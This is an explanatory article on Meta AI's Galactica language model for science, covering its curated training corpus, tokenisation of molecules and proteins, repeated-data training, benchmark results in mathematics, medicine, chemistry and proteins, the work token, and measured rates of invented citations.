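# Galactica: Meta AI's language model for science and its public demo of November 2022

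## What Galactica was and how it was trained

Galactica was a family of language models for science that Meta AI, the artificial intelligence laboratory of Facebook's parent company, released in November 2022. A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it can write by predicting one piece after another. Meta AI's Papers with Code team, which shares its name with a website that pairs machine-learning papers with their software, built Galactica. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) described in *Galactica* how they assembled the training data, trained the models and tested them.

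The models came in five sizes, measured by their number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training. The team's model card, a short information sheet on Hugging Face titled *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, lists 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. On the card, the team wrote that the models' purpose was to study "the automatic organization of science". It expected the main users to be researchers who study language models in science, followed by developers of scientific tools.

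### The case for a scientific language model

The team began with a problem that the engineer Vannevar Bush described in 1945, when he wrote that publication had outgrown anyone's ability to make use of it and looked to computers for a remedy. Taylor and colleagues argued that the problem had only grown. In May 2022 researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to arXiv, a single preprint server, and nobody can read everything even in one field. At the launch, the team described researchers as "buried under a mass of papers", according to The Decoder's *Galactica is an open source language model for scientific progress*.

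The team argued that search engines solve only part of the problem, because they find documents but do not organise the knowledge in them. For organised knowledge, readers turn to Wikipedia or to databases such as UniProt (proteins) and PubChem (chemical compounds), which people have to write and annotate by hand at considerable expense. They proposed that a language model trained on the literature could instead "store, combine and reason about" scientific knowledge directly. The team hoped such a model would find hidden connections between separate lines of research, write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on demand, and link a paper to its code or a protein to a compound. They expected it to become "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge".

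A search engine stores documents in an index and returns them unchanged, while a language model stores only its parameters and generates new text from them. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that a model may blend separate facts together, which they called hallucination. They also thought that very specific facts, such as the sequence of one protein, would probably still require retrieval from an index. They chose to test how much a model could do with its parameters alone. Their argument omits the checking done by the people who write reviews and annotate proteins, and they left the checking of generated text to future work.

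### The corpus

The choice of training text matters a great deal for a model meant to hold scientific knowledge in its parameters. By the team's account, other large models of the time learned from uncurated web crawls, with 300 billion tokens or more for GPT-3 and PaLM. A token is a unit of text that a model processes, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. Galactica's corpus, the text and data used to train it, came from selected sources and was smaller, at 106 billion tokens.

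| Kind of material | Share of tokens | Tokens (billions) | Documents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and abstracts | 83.0% | 88 | 48 |
| Software code from academic projects | 6.9% | 7 | 2 |
| Encyclopedias, textbooks, question-and-answer sites | 6.5% | 7 | 8 |
| Databases of compounds, proteins, genomes and the like | 2.0% | 2 | 2 |
| Selected web pages | 1.0% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tasks written as prompts | 0.3% | 0.4 | 1.3 |
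| Everything else | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.02 |

About 40 million of the 48 million papers in Galactica's training data were only abstracts, according to an appendix to the Galactica paper: 21 million from the medical index PubMed, 19 million from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and 0.3 million from the agricultural index PubAg. The other 8 million or so were full texts, nearly all from arXiv, the biomedical archive PMC and Semantic Scholar. The team used abstracts where the full text was not open access. For roughly five papers in six, the model therefore learned from a summary of the findings, without the methods, data or derivations.

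The proportions reverse when measured in tokens, because abstracts are short. Abstracts supplied about 9 billion of the 88 billion tokens, while the 2 million arXiv papers supplied 35 billion, a third of the entire corpus.

The team also filtered the papers from Semantic Scholar. Citing quality concerns, it left out psychology, business, art, economics, geography, history, political science, philosophy and sociology. It dropped journals with words such as "law", "politics" or "religion", and all papers not in English. It also estimated an impact factor for each journal by comparing the number of citations to its papers with the number of papers, and excluded journals that scored below 1.

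Those filters applied to only one source. Wikipedia contributed 6 million documents, and the question-and-answer site StackExchange contributed its economics section, so the corpus still included some material on the excluded subjects. But its research literature leaned heavily towards natural science, medicine, mathematics and computing. The impact-factor rule also fits poorly with the team's hope that a model would find "hidden gems", since little-cited journals are an obvious place to look for them.

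The team was even more selective with other sources. For web pages, it trained a classifier to spot scientific content, then reviewed the results by hand and kept 200 domains. It used 2 million of PubChem's 110 million compounds and about half a million of UniProt's 227 million proteins, to keep chemical and biological sequences from crowding out ordinary language. It also removed most duplicate passages of 100 bytes or more, which matters for the repetition experiment below.

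### Turning molecules and proteins into tokens

Like most language models, Galactica used a vocabulary in which frequent strings of letters become single tokens. Its vocabulary had 50,000 entries. This method works well for English, where a common word can be one token, but less well for proteins. Standard protein notation gives each amino acid one letter, so a token that merged several letters would hide the individual amino acids. The team therefore split proteins, DNA and chemical formulas into single characters, and numbers into single digits. Markers before and after each sequence showed its type.

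Chemists can write the structure of glycine, the simplest amino acid, on one line as C(C(=O)O)N, in a notation called SMILES. The letters stand for atoms (the notation omits most hydrogen), the brackets enclose branches, and the equals sign marks a double bond. Galactica's tokeniser split this into ten tokens, one for each character, between markers for the start and end of the SMILES string.

The sequences appeared in ordinary documents. A PubChem entry gave a compound's SMILES string, name and molecular weight, and a UniProt entry gave a protein's sequence and a description of its function. To predict the next token in such a document, the model had to learn some relation between the sequence and the words. The team placed the protein sequence at the start of the document half the time and at the end otherwise, so the model could learn to go from sequence to description and from description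 to sequence. Similar markers set off citations and step-by-step reasoning, the latter with the work token.

### Questions and answers in the training mix

The corpus also contained about 1.3 million prompts, which are tasks written as text, usually a question with its answer. One type consisted of a molecule in SMILES notation, a question about whether it would penetrate the blood-brain barrier, and the answer. Prompts about chemical properties accounted for 275 million of the 358 million prompt tokens, and multiple-choice questions for another 31 million. Taylor and colleagues called including prompts in the training corpus "prompt pre-training".

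Prompt pre-training differs from instruction tuning mainly in timing. In instruction tuning, developers take a base model, trained only to continue text, and train it further on a concentrated set of tasks. Prompt pre-training mixes the tasks into the main training run, where each example appears just over four times among billions of tokens of other material. The team had noticed that small models with task-specific training were outperforming much larger ones without it. This suggested to them that the small models already contained the relevant knowledge but needed training on the form of the task. If so, including the tasks early might make up for a smaller corpus or model. It would also give users a model that worked without further training.

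The team expected prompt pre-training to favour the chosen tasks less strongly than instruction tuning does, and to be less likely to harm performance on other tasks. It did not compare the two methods, and recommended instruction tuning as follow-up work. Prompt pre-training also makes Galactica's scores harder to interpret, because the corpus included training examples from some of the tests. The team labelled results on those tests in-domain and the others out-of-domain. Galactica was still close to a base model, despite the questions and answers in its corpus. The team described no later stage of training that might have taught it to follow instructions in general or to decline requests.

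### Training and the repeated-data experiment

All five models used the transformer, the standard neural network design for language models, and could process 2,048 tokens at a time. The average arXiv paper in the corpus was about 17,500 tokens long, so the models processed most full papers in pieces. The team trained the largest model on 128 nodes (servers) of Nvidia A100 processors and chose a size of 120 billion parameters so that the finished model would run on a single node.

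A corpus of 106 billion tokens was small for models of this size. Chinchilla, a 70B model from DeepMind that had outperformed much larger models earlier in 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Taylor and colleagues made up part of the difference by repeating the data, training for about 4.25 epochs (complete passes through the corpus), or 450 billion tokens. Repetition risks overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on text it has not seen. Overfitting can be detected by a rise in validation loss, the prediction error on text held back from training.

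The loss fell through four epochs for every size of model. Only the 120B model showed signs of overfitting. Its loss jumped on every type of source at the start of the fifth epoch, and the team stopped training there. Scores on 57 mostly non-scientific tasks from BIG-bench showed no sign of harm from repeating the data. On a set of 51 proteins chosen to have no close relatives in the training data, however, the 120B model began to overfit earlier, at the start of the fourth epoch, and the team concluded that less repetition would probably be better for proteins.

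Training stopped after the final jump in loss, so nobody knows whether the loss would have fallen again. It had done so earlier in the 30B and 120B models, after stretches where it levelled off or rose.

The result surprised the team because of a study from six months earlier. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) had trained models on data that was 90% unique, with a small subset repeated many times to fill the other 10%. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, a model with 800M parameters performed about as well as one half its size. They suspected that memorising the subset used up much of the model's capacity. They extrapolated from their results to predict that as few as two repeats would significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, though they thought longer training would reduce the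 harm.

The team repeated Galactica's whole corpus about four times and did not single out a small portion for memorising. Much heavier repetition does harm performance. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) describes experiments that repeated about 134 million tokens 256 times. Even with measures against overfitting, the resulting models performed substantially worse than models trained on fresh data. The paper expects a smaller gap in more typical cases, such as a trillion tokens repeated ten times.

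What Taylor and colleagues lacked was a control. Their curves show that a second, third and fourth pass helped, but not how much better the same amount of fresh text would have been. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, pointed this out and ran the comparison, training more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. One model of 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a twin that saw 178 billion tokens once. They summarised the decline in value with a formula for the amount of fresh data that a repeated corpus is worth:

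D′ = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15.4. By this formula, Galactica's 450 billion training tokens would have been worth about as much as 416 billion unique tokens, which is more than 90% of the total.

Taylor and colleagues suspected that repetition worked because their corpus was of high quality, or because there is more to learn from each token of scientific data, but they left the question open. The experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues weaken both explanations. They found that four epochs did no harm on C4, a general collection of web text, so the result doesn't depend on scientific data or careful curation.

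They also calculated that, for the same computing budget, a 40B model trained for 12.75 epochs would have been better than Galactica's 120B model trained for 4.25, though they cautioned that the exact numbers would differ for a scientific corpus. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) disputed this advice in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They objected that the formula above lets repeated data become worthless but never harmful, and added a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. Under their law, a larger model trained for fewer epochs is better once computing power is plentiful. In one trial with 500 million unique tokens, their choice of 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, against 19.3 for the older law's 950 million parameters and seven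 epochs.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, traced much of the disagreement to what each study held constant. When the corpus stays the same and the model grows, the best number of epochs falls, in their runs from about 15 at 127M parameters to 4 at 2B. When the corpus grows along with the model, it hardly changes. Galactica fits the first case, with five models on one corpus and only the largest overfitting. They also estimated the point at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

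critical epochs ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24

For Galactica, the formula gives about 3.7 epochs for the 120B model and 5.2 for the 30B model. The team trained for 4.25 epochs, which falls between the two. The match is suggestive at best, because the formula is based on models with at most 361 million parameters.

The same formula puts the critical point for the proposed 40B alternative at about 6 epochs, about half the recommended 12.75. But Chai and Xiong also give some support to the view that 120B was too large. They predicted that, for a fixed corpus, loss would be lowest at around three unique tokens per parameter. Galactica 120B had 0.9, and the 30B model had 3.5. Nobody has tested at Galactica's scale whether a smaller model would have served the team better.

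*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes training on repeated data as now prevalent, particularly extra passes over high-quality data. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) supports the claim in its title with a theoretical analysis of a simpler kind of model. If this holds for models like Galactica, its corpus could be repeated more times than the small ones used in most experiments. Much current work concerns regularisation, the techniques that restrain overfitting, which *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes as back in prominence. Galactica used two of them: dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's signals during training, and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, at a setting of 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about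 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates, from experiments on 200 million tokens, that stronger regularisation, larger models and combining the predictions of several models could together match its baseline with about a fifth of the data.

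## Test results in science, mathematics and general language

Taylor and colleagues tested how well Galactica could recall scientific facts, solve mathematics problems, answer exam questions, and interpret molecules and proteins. They compared it mainly with general models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and two openly available models, Meta's OPT and the BigScience collaboration's BLOOM. Galactica usually answered zero-shot, without worked examples before the question, while the other models were usually given five. Galactica's training corpus contained about 257,000 multiple-choice questions with answers, which made the lack of examples less of a handicap.

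### Recalling equations and facts

For the first test, the team collected 434 popular equations from chemistry, physics, mathematics, statistics and economics. They gave the model an equation's name, such as Bessel's differential equation, and asked for the equation in LaTeX, the typesetting code scientists use for formulas. The team marked the answers by hand because an equation can have several correct forms.

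On a test of LaTeX equations, Galactica 120B got 68.2% right, against 49.0% for GPT-3, 21.4% for BLOOM and 8.9% for OPT. Scores rose steadily with model size, from 0.5% for the smallest Galactica. They also varied by field, from 83.5% in mathematics to 36.4% in economics, one of the subjects the team had filtered out of its Semantic Scholar papers.

Galactica did much worse on obscure facts than on popular equations, which appear in many papers and textbooks, though it usually still beat the other models. It correctly predicted the products of 43.1% of chemical reactions and the group of 29.4% of minerals, compared with 35.1% and 18.3% for GPT-3. It placed 24.2% of galaxy clusters in the right constellation, slightly more than OPT's 21.7%, and scored 21.0% on questions about the 20 common amino acids. On BioLAMA, a collection of biomedical facts, it scored 8.0%, below GPT-3 (8.4%) and BLOOM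 (9.7%).

The team suspected that the BioLAMA prompts were hard for every model without examples, which is plausible because no model reached 10%. But users looking things up don't supply worked examples either, so the low score is still relevant to a lookup tool.

During development, the team also used these tests to find gaps in the corpus and decide what to add, which gave Galactica an advantage over the general models.

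### How the work token works

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits how much it can work out before it begins to answer. Chain-of-thought prompting gets around the limit by having the model write out intermediate steps, usually after seeing examples of step-by-step solutions. Taylor and colleagues objected that someone has to find a prompt that works reliably, and that most written solutions omit the small steps people do in their heads.

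Meta AI's researchers trained Galactica to write out its reasoning by adding 21,543 worked problems to the training corpus. The reasoning in each problem is enclosed by an opening and a closing work token, so adding the opening token after a question prompts the model to show its working.

The team illustrated this with a needle 35 mm long resting on water at 20°C. The question asks how much force, beyond the needle's weight, it takes to lift the needle off the surface, given a surface tension σ of 0.0728 newtons per metre. The working goes as follows:

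1. Surface tension is force divided by length: σ = F/L.
2. The water pulls on both sides of the needle, so L is 2 × 0.035 metres.
3. Rearranging gives F = 0.0728 × (2 × 0.035).
4. A short Python program does the multiplication, rounds the result to five decimal places and saves it to a file.
5. Further markers call for a computer to run the program and read the file, which contains 0.0051. The working ends there, and the answer is 0.0051 newtons.

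An ordinary computer does the arithmetic in the last two steps, because it is much better at it than a language model. But the team never used this feature in its experiments, so when Galactica wrote a program during a test, it also had to predict the program's output as it would any other text.

The worked problems were few and not very varied. The team generated 9,314 of them from 50 templates by changing the numbers. Another 7,473 came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 3,835 came from Khan Academy exercises. The team wrote the remaining 921 itself and considered them the best. It noticed that longer workings were more likely to contain a mistake. The team also noticed that the model made more errors when it imitated the GSM8K examples, which led the model to write too many programs.

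### Mathematics

The team used two mathematics tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, and the team grouped five of its subjects as mathematics. MATH consists of competition problems for which the model must produce its own answer.

| Model and method | MMLU mathematics | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B, five examples | 35.7% | – |
| Galactica 120B, direct answer | 35.8% | – |
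| Galactica 120B, work token | 41.3% | 16.6% |
| Galactica 120B, five chain-of-thought examples | – | 20.4% |
| PaLM 540B, five chain-of-thought examples | – | 8.8% |
| Minerva 540B, five chain-of-thought examples | – | 33.6% |

On MMLU mathematics, Galactica and Chinchilla performed equally well when both answered directly. Galactica scored higher only when it used its work token to reason step by step, and the team did not report Chinchilla's score with step-by-step reasoning.

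Judging by the subject scores, elementary mathematics accounts for nearly four-fifths of the additional correct answers. The score there rose from 38.1% to 54.2%. The training would be expected to help most in this subject, since about half of the worked problems came from GSM8K and Khan Academy. In abstract algebra, the token lowered the score from 33.0% to 27.0%.

Weighting each subject's score by its number of questions gives Galactica an average of about 43.8% with the token, higher than the published 41.3%. The same method reproduces the published averages for Chinchilla and for Galactica without the token. If the subject scores are correct, the published average understates the token's effect.

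An appendix to the Galactica paper gives a wider comparison on 261 questions in 16 subjects, including physics, chemistry and engineering. Galactica scored 42.4% with the work token, and PaLM scored 19.1% with chain-of-thought. PaLM's score is a poor baseline because it is below the 25% expected from guessing. The team also reported that both models did worse on these questions when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning in elementary mathematics evidently did not extend to science questions in general.

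Galactica's headline result on MATH, 20.4%, came from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, with the same five examples that PaLM and Minerva received, rather than from the work token. Taylor and colleagues cited the score in their introduction right after describing their "reasoning token approach", so readers can easily miss the distinction. The work token scored lower at both sizes tested, with 16.6% against 20.4% for the 120B model and 11.4% against 12.7% for the 30B model, although it was used without examples.

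The comparison with PaLM is more solid, because both models were given the same prompt and PaLM had more than four times as many parameters. Their training text differed. By the team's account, half of PaLM's corpus was social media conversations. Galactica's included arXiv papers, a collection of proofs, and the Khan Academy exercises, which come from a practice set released alongside MATH. Minerva is PaLM with further training on mathematical text, which raised its score from 8.8% to 33.6%. These results are good evidence that training on mathematical text improves a model's mathematics, and weaker evidence for the benefit of anything particular to Galactica's design.

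Sun, Luo and colleagues (2024) later retested the 30B model without giving it examples, and reported the results in *SciDFM*. It scored 8.7% on MATH, somewhat below the original results. It scored 13.7% on GSM8K, even though its training corpus included the GSM8K training problems. Meta's general model Llama 2 13B scored 22.8% on GSM8K. Taylor and colleagues had published no GSM8K score for Galactica.

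### Exam questions in science and medicine

Two of the results in the Galactica paper's abstract come from in-domain tests, PubMedQA and MedMCQA. In PubMedQA, the model reads a research abstract and answers a question with yes, no or maybe, so the task tests reading more than memory. MedMCQA consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A third medical test, MedQA, was out-of-domain and uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

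| Test | Training questions in the corpus | Galactica 120B | Earlier best cited by the team | Flan-PaLM 540B, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 495 | 77.6% | 72.2% | 79.0% |
| MedMCQA | 180,894 | 52.9% | 41.0% | 57.6% |
| MedQA | none | 44.4% | 44.6% | 67.6% |

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), which appeared a month after Galactica, reported the scores for Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. Flan-PaLM beat Galactica by a small margin on PubMedQA and MedMCQA, and by 23 points on MedQA. PubMedGPT, which had only 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on biomedical papers, also beat Galactica on MedQA, with 50.3%. Galactica's medical results were much stronger where it had been trained on the same kind of question.

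A month before Galactica's release, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022) reported in *BioGPT* that a fine-tuned model of 347 million parameters had scored 78.2% on PubMedQA. That is three more correct answers than Galactica gave on the 500-question test, so Galactica's score was not the new record its team claimed.

PubMedQA is a poor way to rank strong models. A single human annotator scored 78.0%, and *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) attributes most of the remaining errors by strong models to noise in the answer key. *BioMedLM* (2024) reports a zero-shot score of 75.2% for GPT-4, which is lower than Galactica's, but few people would conclude that Galactica was the better model. In the same comparison, fine-tuned models with 340 million to 2.7 billion parameters beat Galactica's 94.3% on BioASQ, another biomedical test that was in-domain for Galactica,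 though it has only 140 test questions.

Galactica did set a record on MedMCQA, and *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* cites its score as the best at the time. By May 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 had reached 72.3%.

MMLU is a better test of what Galactica had learned from its training text, because the team had not included any MMLU training questions. The main results compare Galactica with Chinchilla in 19 subjects, all answered directly, and Chinchilla did better in 12. Galactica did better in college mathematics (43.0% against 32.0%) and high-school computer science (70.0% against 58.0%). Chinchilla did better in biology, chemistry, physics and astronomy, and in high-school statistics it led by 58.8% to 41.2%. One of Galactica's seven wins, in medical genetics, depended on the 30B model's score of 70.0%; the 120B model scored 68.0%, below Chinchilla's 69.0%.

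Taylor and colleagues attributed the pattern to the corpus, which consisted mostly of research papers and had little school-level material. They put the other 37 MMLU subjects in an appendix, describing them as social sciences and other fields, and Chinchilla scored higher on all of them. Galactica's corpus barely covered many of these subjects, such as law and history, but they also include anatomy (70.4% for Chinchilla against 58.5% for Galactica), virology (53.6% against 48.2%), conceptual physics (67.2% against 50.6%) and professional medicine (75.4% against 59.6%). Chinchilla, a general model with little more than half as many parameters as Galactica but trained on about three times as many tokens, scored higher in most of the sciences that MMLU covers.

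Galactica beat OPT and BLOOM by wide margins on nearly all of MMLU, but some of the other two models' scores are suspiciously low. Both got 0.0% in jurisprudence, where guessing should yield about 25%, and under 7% in high-school European history. This suggests a fault in the prompts or the marking, so the margins may overstate Galactica's lead.

To check for leakage of test questions into the training data, the team removed every MMLU question that shared 13 consecutive words or symbols with that data and recalculated the scores. Most changed by less than one percentage point. In US history, the team removed over half the questions, but the score rose only from 58.3% to 58.6%. This check cannot detect reworded questions, but it makes simple copying an unlikely explanation for the MMLU results.

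### General language tasks

Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica on the same 57 BIG-bench tasks they had used in the repeated-data experiment, and were surprised that a scientific model did well. The tasks include spotting anachronisms and metaphors, and they gave every model five examples. Galactica 120B averaged 48.7%, ahead of OPT-175B at 43.4% and BLOOM at 42.6%. These averages give more weight to tasks with more questions. When each task counts equally, Galactica's lead over OPT shrinks from 5.3 points to 2.7.

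Galactica beat OPT on 34 of the 57 tasks. It scored much higher than OPT on physics (65.5% against 42.8%) and on working out what a speaker implies (69.9% against 49.6%), but much lower on recommending films (36.8% against 52.6%) and reasoning about fantasy worlds (52.7% against 69.2%).

The team attributed Galactica's BIG-bench results to the quality of its corpus. It avoided BIG-bench's prompt style in training, but the corpus included question sets with little to do with science, among them 29,502 questions from English reading exams and 9,644 on common sense. Training on these could have helped with BIG-bench. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that they had not separated the effect of the prompts from that of the scientific text, which would have required training a second model without the prompts. They left this to future work.

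The comparison has no scores for PaLM, which had already exceeded average human performance on BIG-bench, according to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. Galactica outperformed the open models of its day, but the comparison does not show that it outperformed general models overall.

### Molecules

Chemists name organic compounds by a long set of rules from the international body IUPAC. To test whether Galactica had learned these rules, the team gave it the SMILES strings of 17,052 compounds held back from training and asked for their names. A separate program then converted each name back into a structure to check whether it matched the original.

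Galactica 120B named 39.2% of the molecules correctly, up from 15.4% for the 30B model. About 9% of its names were invalid, and roughly half were valid names for the wrong molecule, an error that a reader without specialist software could easily overlook. The team also examined which atoms the model gave most weight to as it wrote each part of a name. For "amino", the model gave most weight to the nitrogen group that the word refers to, which suggests that it was using the molecule's structure.

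Other results suggest a weaker grasp of chemistry. Molecular weight is the sum of the weights of a molecule's atoms, and the PubChem entries in the training data included it. But the 120B model's typical error in predicting it was about 87 units, more than the weight of a glycine molecule (75) and larger than the 30B model's error of 77.

MoleculeNet covers more practical questions, such as whether a compound is toxic or blocks HIV. The team tested Galactica on six of its datasets and included their training portions in the corpus, so this was an in-domain test. The scores measure how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Galactica 120B averaged 0.690, hardly better than the 30B model's 0.687. Uni-Mol, a specialised model that uses the three-dimensional shape of molecules and was trained on ten times as many molecules as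 Galactica, averaged 0.770. Taylor and colleagues noted that Galactica had no information about geometry, which often determines how a molecule behaves.

Galactica's specialised training helped here. Sun and colleagues reported an average of 0.718 for the 30B model on five of these datasets, against 0.593 for OpenAI's much later GPT-4o. But when they asked the 6.7B model to design molecules from written descriptions, 99.2% of its answers were valid molecules and none matched the target.

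### Proteins

The protein tests show most clearly how much Galactica's performance depended on similar examples in its training data. UniProt labels proteins with keywords for their location and function, such as "cell membrane" or "ion transport", and the team tested how well Galactica could predict these keywords from the amino acid sequence alone. The team used three sets of proteins held back from training and scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted keywords that were correct with the share of correct keywords that the model predicted.

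| Held-back proteins | Galactica 6.7B | Galactica 30B | Galactica 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection (5,456) | 25.1% | 40.8% | 48.7% |
| Elephants, manatees and their relatives (109) | 33.3% | 42.6% | 54.5% |
| Proteins chosen to limit similarity to the training data (167) | 18.4% | 22.0% | 21.9% |

Larger models kept improving on the first two sets but levelled off on the third. The elephant set may be a less demanding test than it sounds. The model had never seen a protein from these animals, but animals share many proteins in slightly different versions. In the team's example, the 30B model predicted every keyword for an African elephant protein, and the corpus contained a horse protein that was 91.8% identical.

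A test of plain sequence prediction showed the same pattern. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so guessing evenly among the 20 common amino acids would give a perplexity of 20. On the elephant set, perplexity fell from 12.5 for the 1.3B model to 3.1 for the 120B model. On the 51 proteins without close relatives in the corpus, it fell only from 17.6 to 17.3, which is little better than guessing.

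Taylor and colleagues concluded that Galactica had learned to match a sequence with similar ones from its training. They suggested that such models could become an alternative to BLAST, the standard program for finding related sequences. However, biologists with an unfamiliar protein can already use BLAST, which shows them the related proteins it has found. There was some evidence against the matching explanation when the team asked for free-text descriptions of function. Scores on the third set then rose with model size, from 0.137 for the 30B model to 0.252 for the 120B model. These scores measured word overlap with the official description, which a model can partly achieve with stock phrases.

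### Later scores and reasoning models

Taylor and colleagues suspected in 2022 that language models could in principle solve problems like those in MATH, and later models have done so. *ELBench* (2026) reports scores in the high eighties and nineties for leading models on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and treats it as one of its easier components.

Researchers have since moved to much harder problems. The top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of problems that would occupy a professional mathematician. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the best scores on this tier were close to zero in April 2025, about 10% that October, and around 90% by the summer of 2026.

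The same account attributes much of the progress to reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, to longer reasoning before the answer, and to models that use outside programs for calculation. The needle example anticipated the use of outside programs, though the team never included them in Galactica's tests. The team had expected training on reasoning to improve through more and better worked examples.

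*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) treats the work token as a forerunner of today's reasoning models. It credits Galactica with the idea of setting aside part of the output for step-by-step reasoning, and traces that idea through OpenAI's o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1, which also puts its reasoning between a pair of markers. This resemblance doesn't establish that OpenAI or DeepSeek borrowed from Galactica. Galactica has a more direct link to later work at Meta AI through Ross Taylor, the Galactica paper's lead author, who went on to head the reasoning team there, according to Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*.

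## Invented citations, safety tests and stated limitations

In the exam and recall tests, Galactica gave short answers that the team could mark right or wrong. Taylor and colleagues also wanted it to write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, which would need references so that readers could check the text against published work. The team therefore trained Galactica to write citations.

### How Galactica produced a citation

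The team converted the citations in its training papers to a common format, with the cited paper's title and first author's surname between an opening and a closing marker. A citation of the original paper on long short-term memory, for example, became "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between the markers. Galactica learned to predict these entries like any other text. To get a reference, a user ended a sentence with the opening marker, and the model generated a title and a surname token by token.

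Galactica generated citations without looking anything up, so it could combine a plausible title with the name of a real researcher in the field and cite a paper that does not exist. A retrieval system returns only existing papers, although they can be irrelevant.

Taylor and colleagues compared Galactica's citations with the results of two kinds of retrieval. They asked for the papers that introduced 644 machine-learning methods and datasets listed on Papers with Code, using prompts such as "In this paper we use ResNet method" followed by the marker that opens a citation. They did the same for 110 concepts from other fields, such as the Breit-Wigner distribution in physics. They also took 1,869 passages from arXiv papers held back from training, cut each one off just before a citation, and asked for the missing citation.

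| Test | Galactica 120B | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning methods and datasets | 51.9% | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| Concepts from other fields | 69.1% | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Passages from arXiv papers | 36.6% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

The keyword search matched words in each paper's title, abstract and snippets of text that cited it. The search by meaning turned passages and papers into lists of numbers and looked for the closest match. The team had fine-tuned it on 10 million pairs of passages and cited papers.

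Galactica won every comparison by a wide margin. Its corpus included 13,430 documents from Papers with Code, which may have helped with the methods listed there, but its lead was larger in other fields. The comparison favours search engines less than everyday use would, because people look through a list of results. The team did not report how often the right paper appeared further down the list.

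The 120B model gave the wrong citation for nearly half of the machine-learning concepts and almost two-thirds of the arXiv passages. The arXiv figure probably overstates the errors, since several papers may suit a passage and the test accepted only the one the passage originally cited.

The team also checked whether Galactica favoured popular papers. It counted how often each predicted paper and each actually cited paper appeared in the corpus, then measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance). The gap shrank as the models grew, though the 120B model retained some bias towards popular papers. A small gap doesn't mean that the citations are right, because a model could cite the wrong papers and still match the overall pattern of popularity.

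### How often the cited papers did not exist

An appendix to the Galactica paper counts invented citations separately from other mistakes. The team had considered identifying each paper by an alphanumeric code instead of its title. To compare the two formats, it trained models of 6.7 billion parameters and asked them for the papers behind 1,705 machine-learning methods. It classed each answer as correct, hallucinated or otherwise incorrect, and grouped the answers by how often the training data mentioned the paper.

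| Mentions of the paper | Titles: correct | Titles: hallucinated | Titles: otherwise wrong | Codes: correct | Codes: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 2–4 | 30.4% | 38.6% | 31.1% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 3.0% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% |

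When the data mentioned a paper only once, the model that used titles invented a citation about four times as often as it gave the right one. The rate of invented citations fell quickly as mentions increased, reaching zero for papers with at least 500. That zero is weak evidence because the percentages for that group are consistent with a total of only 14 methods. In a parallel test on 4,735 datasets, the model still invented 6.1% of citations in the most-mentioned group. For datasets mentioned once, it invented 62.5% and got 1.4% right.

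Identifying papers by code instead of title greatly reduced hallucination but gave fewer correct answers for all except the most-mentioned papers. For methods with one mention, 94.7% of the codes belonged to real but incorrect papers. Codes were probably harder to get right because a model has to memorise them, whereas a title often shares words with the passage that cites it, so the model can partly work it out. That overlap also makes it easy to invent a convincing title for a paper that doesn't exist. Taylor and colleagues chose titles because they were more accurate, and acknowledged that this meant more hallucination.

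"Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science" does not give this breakdown for the 120B model. It does report that titles were more prone to hallucination in smaller models, and the 120B model scored 51.9% on the Papers with Code test against 32.0% for the 6.7B model, so its rate of invention was probably lower, though how much lower is unknown. The pattern is awkward for a research tool in any case, because researchers benefit most from help with papers that few people cite, and the smaller model invented most on those papers.

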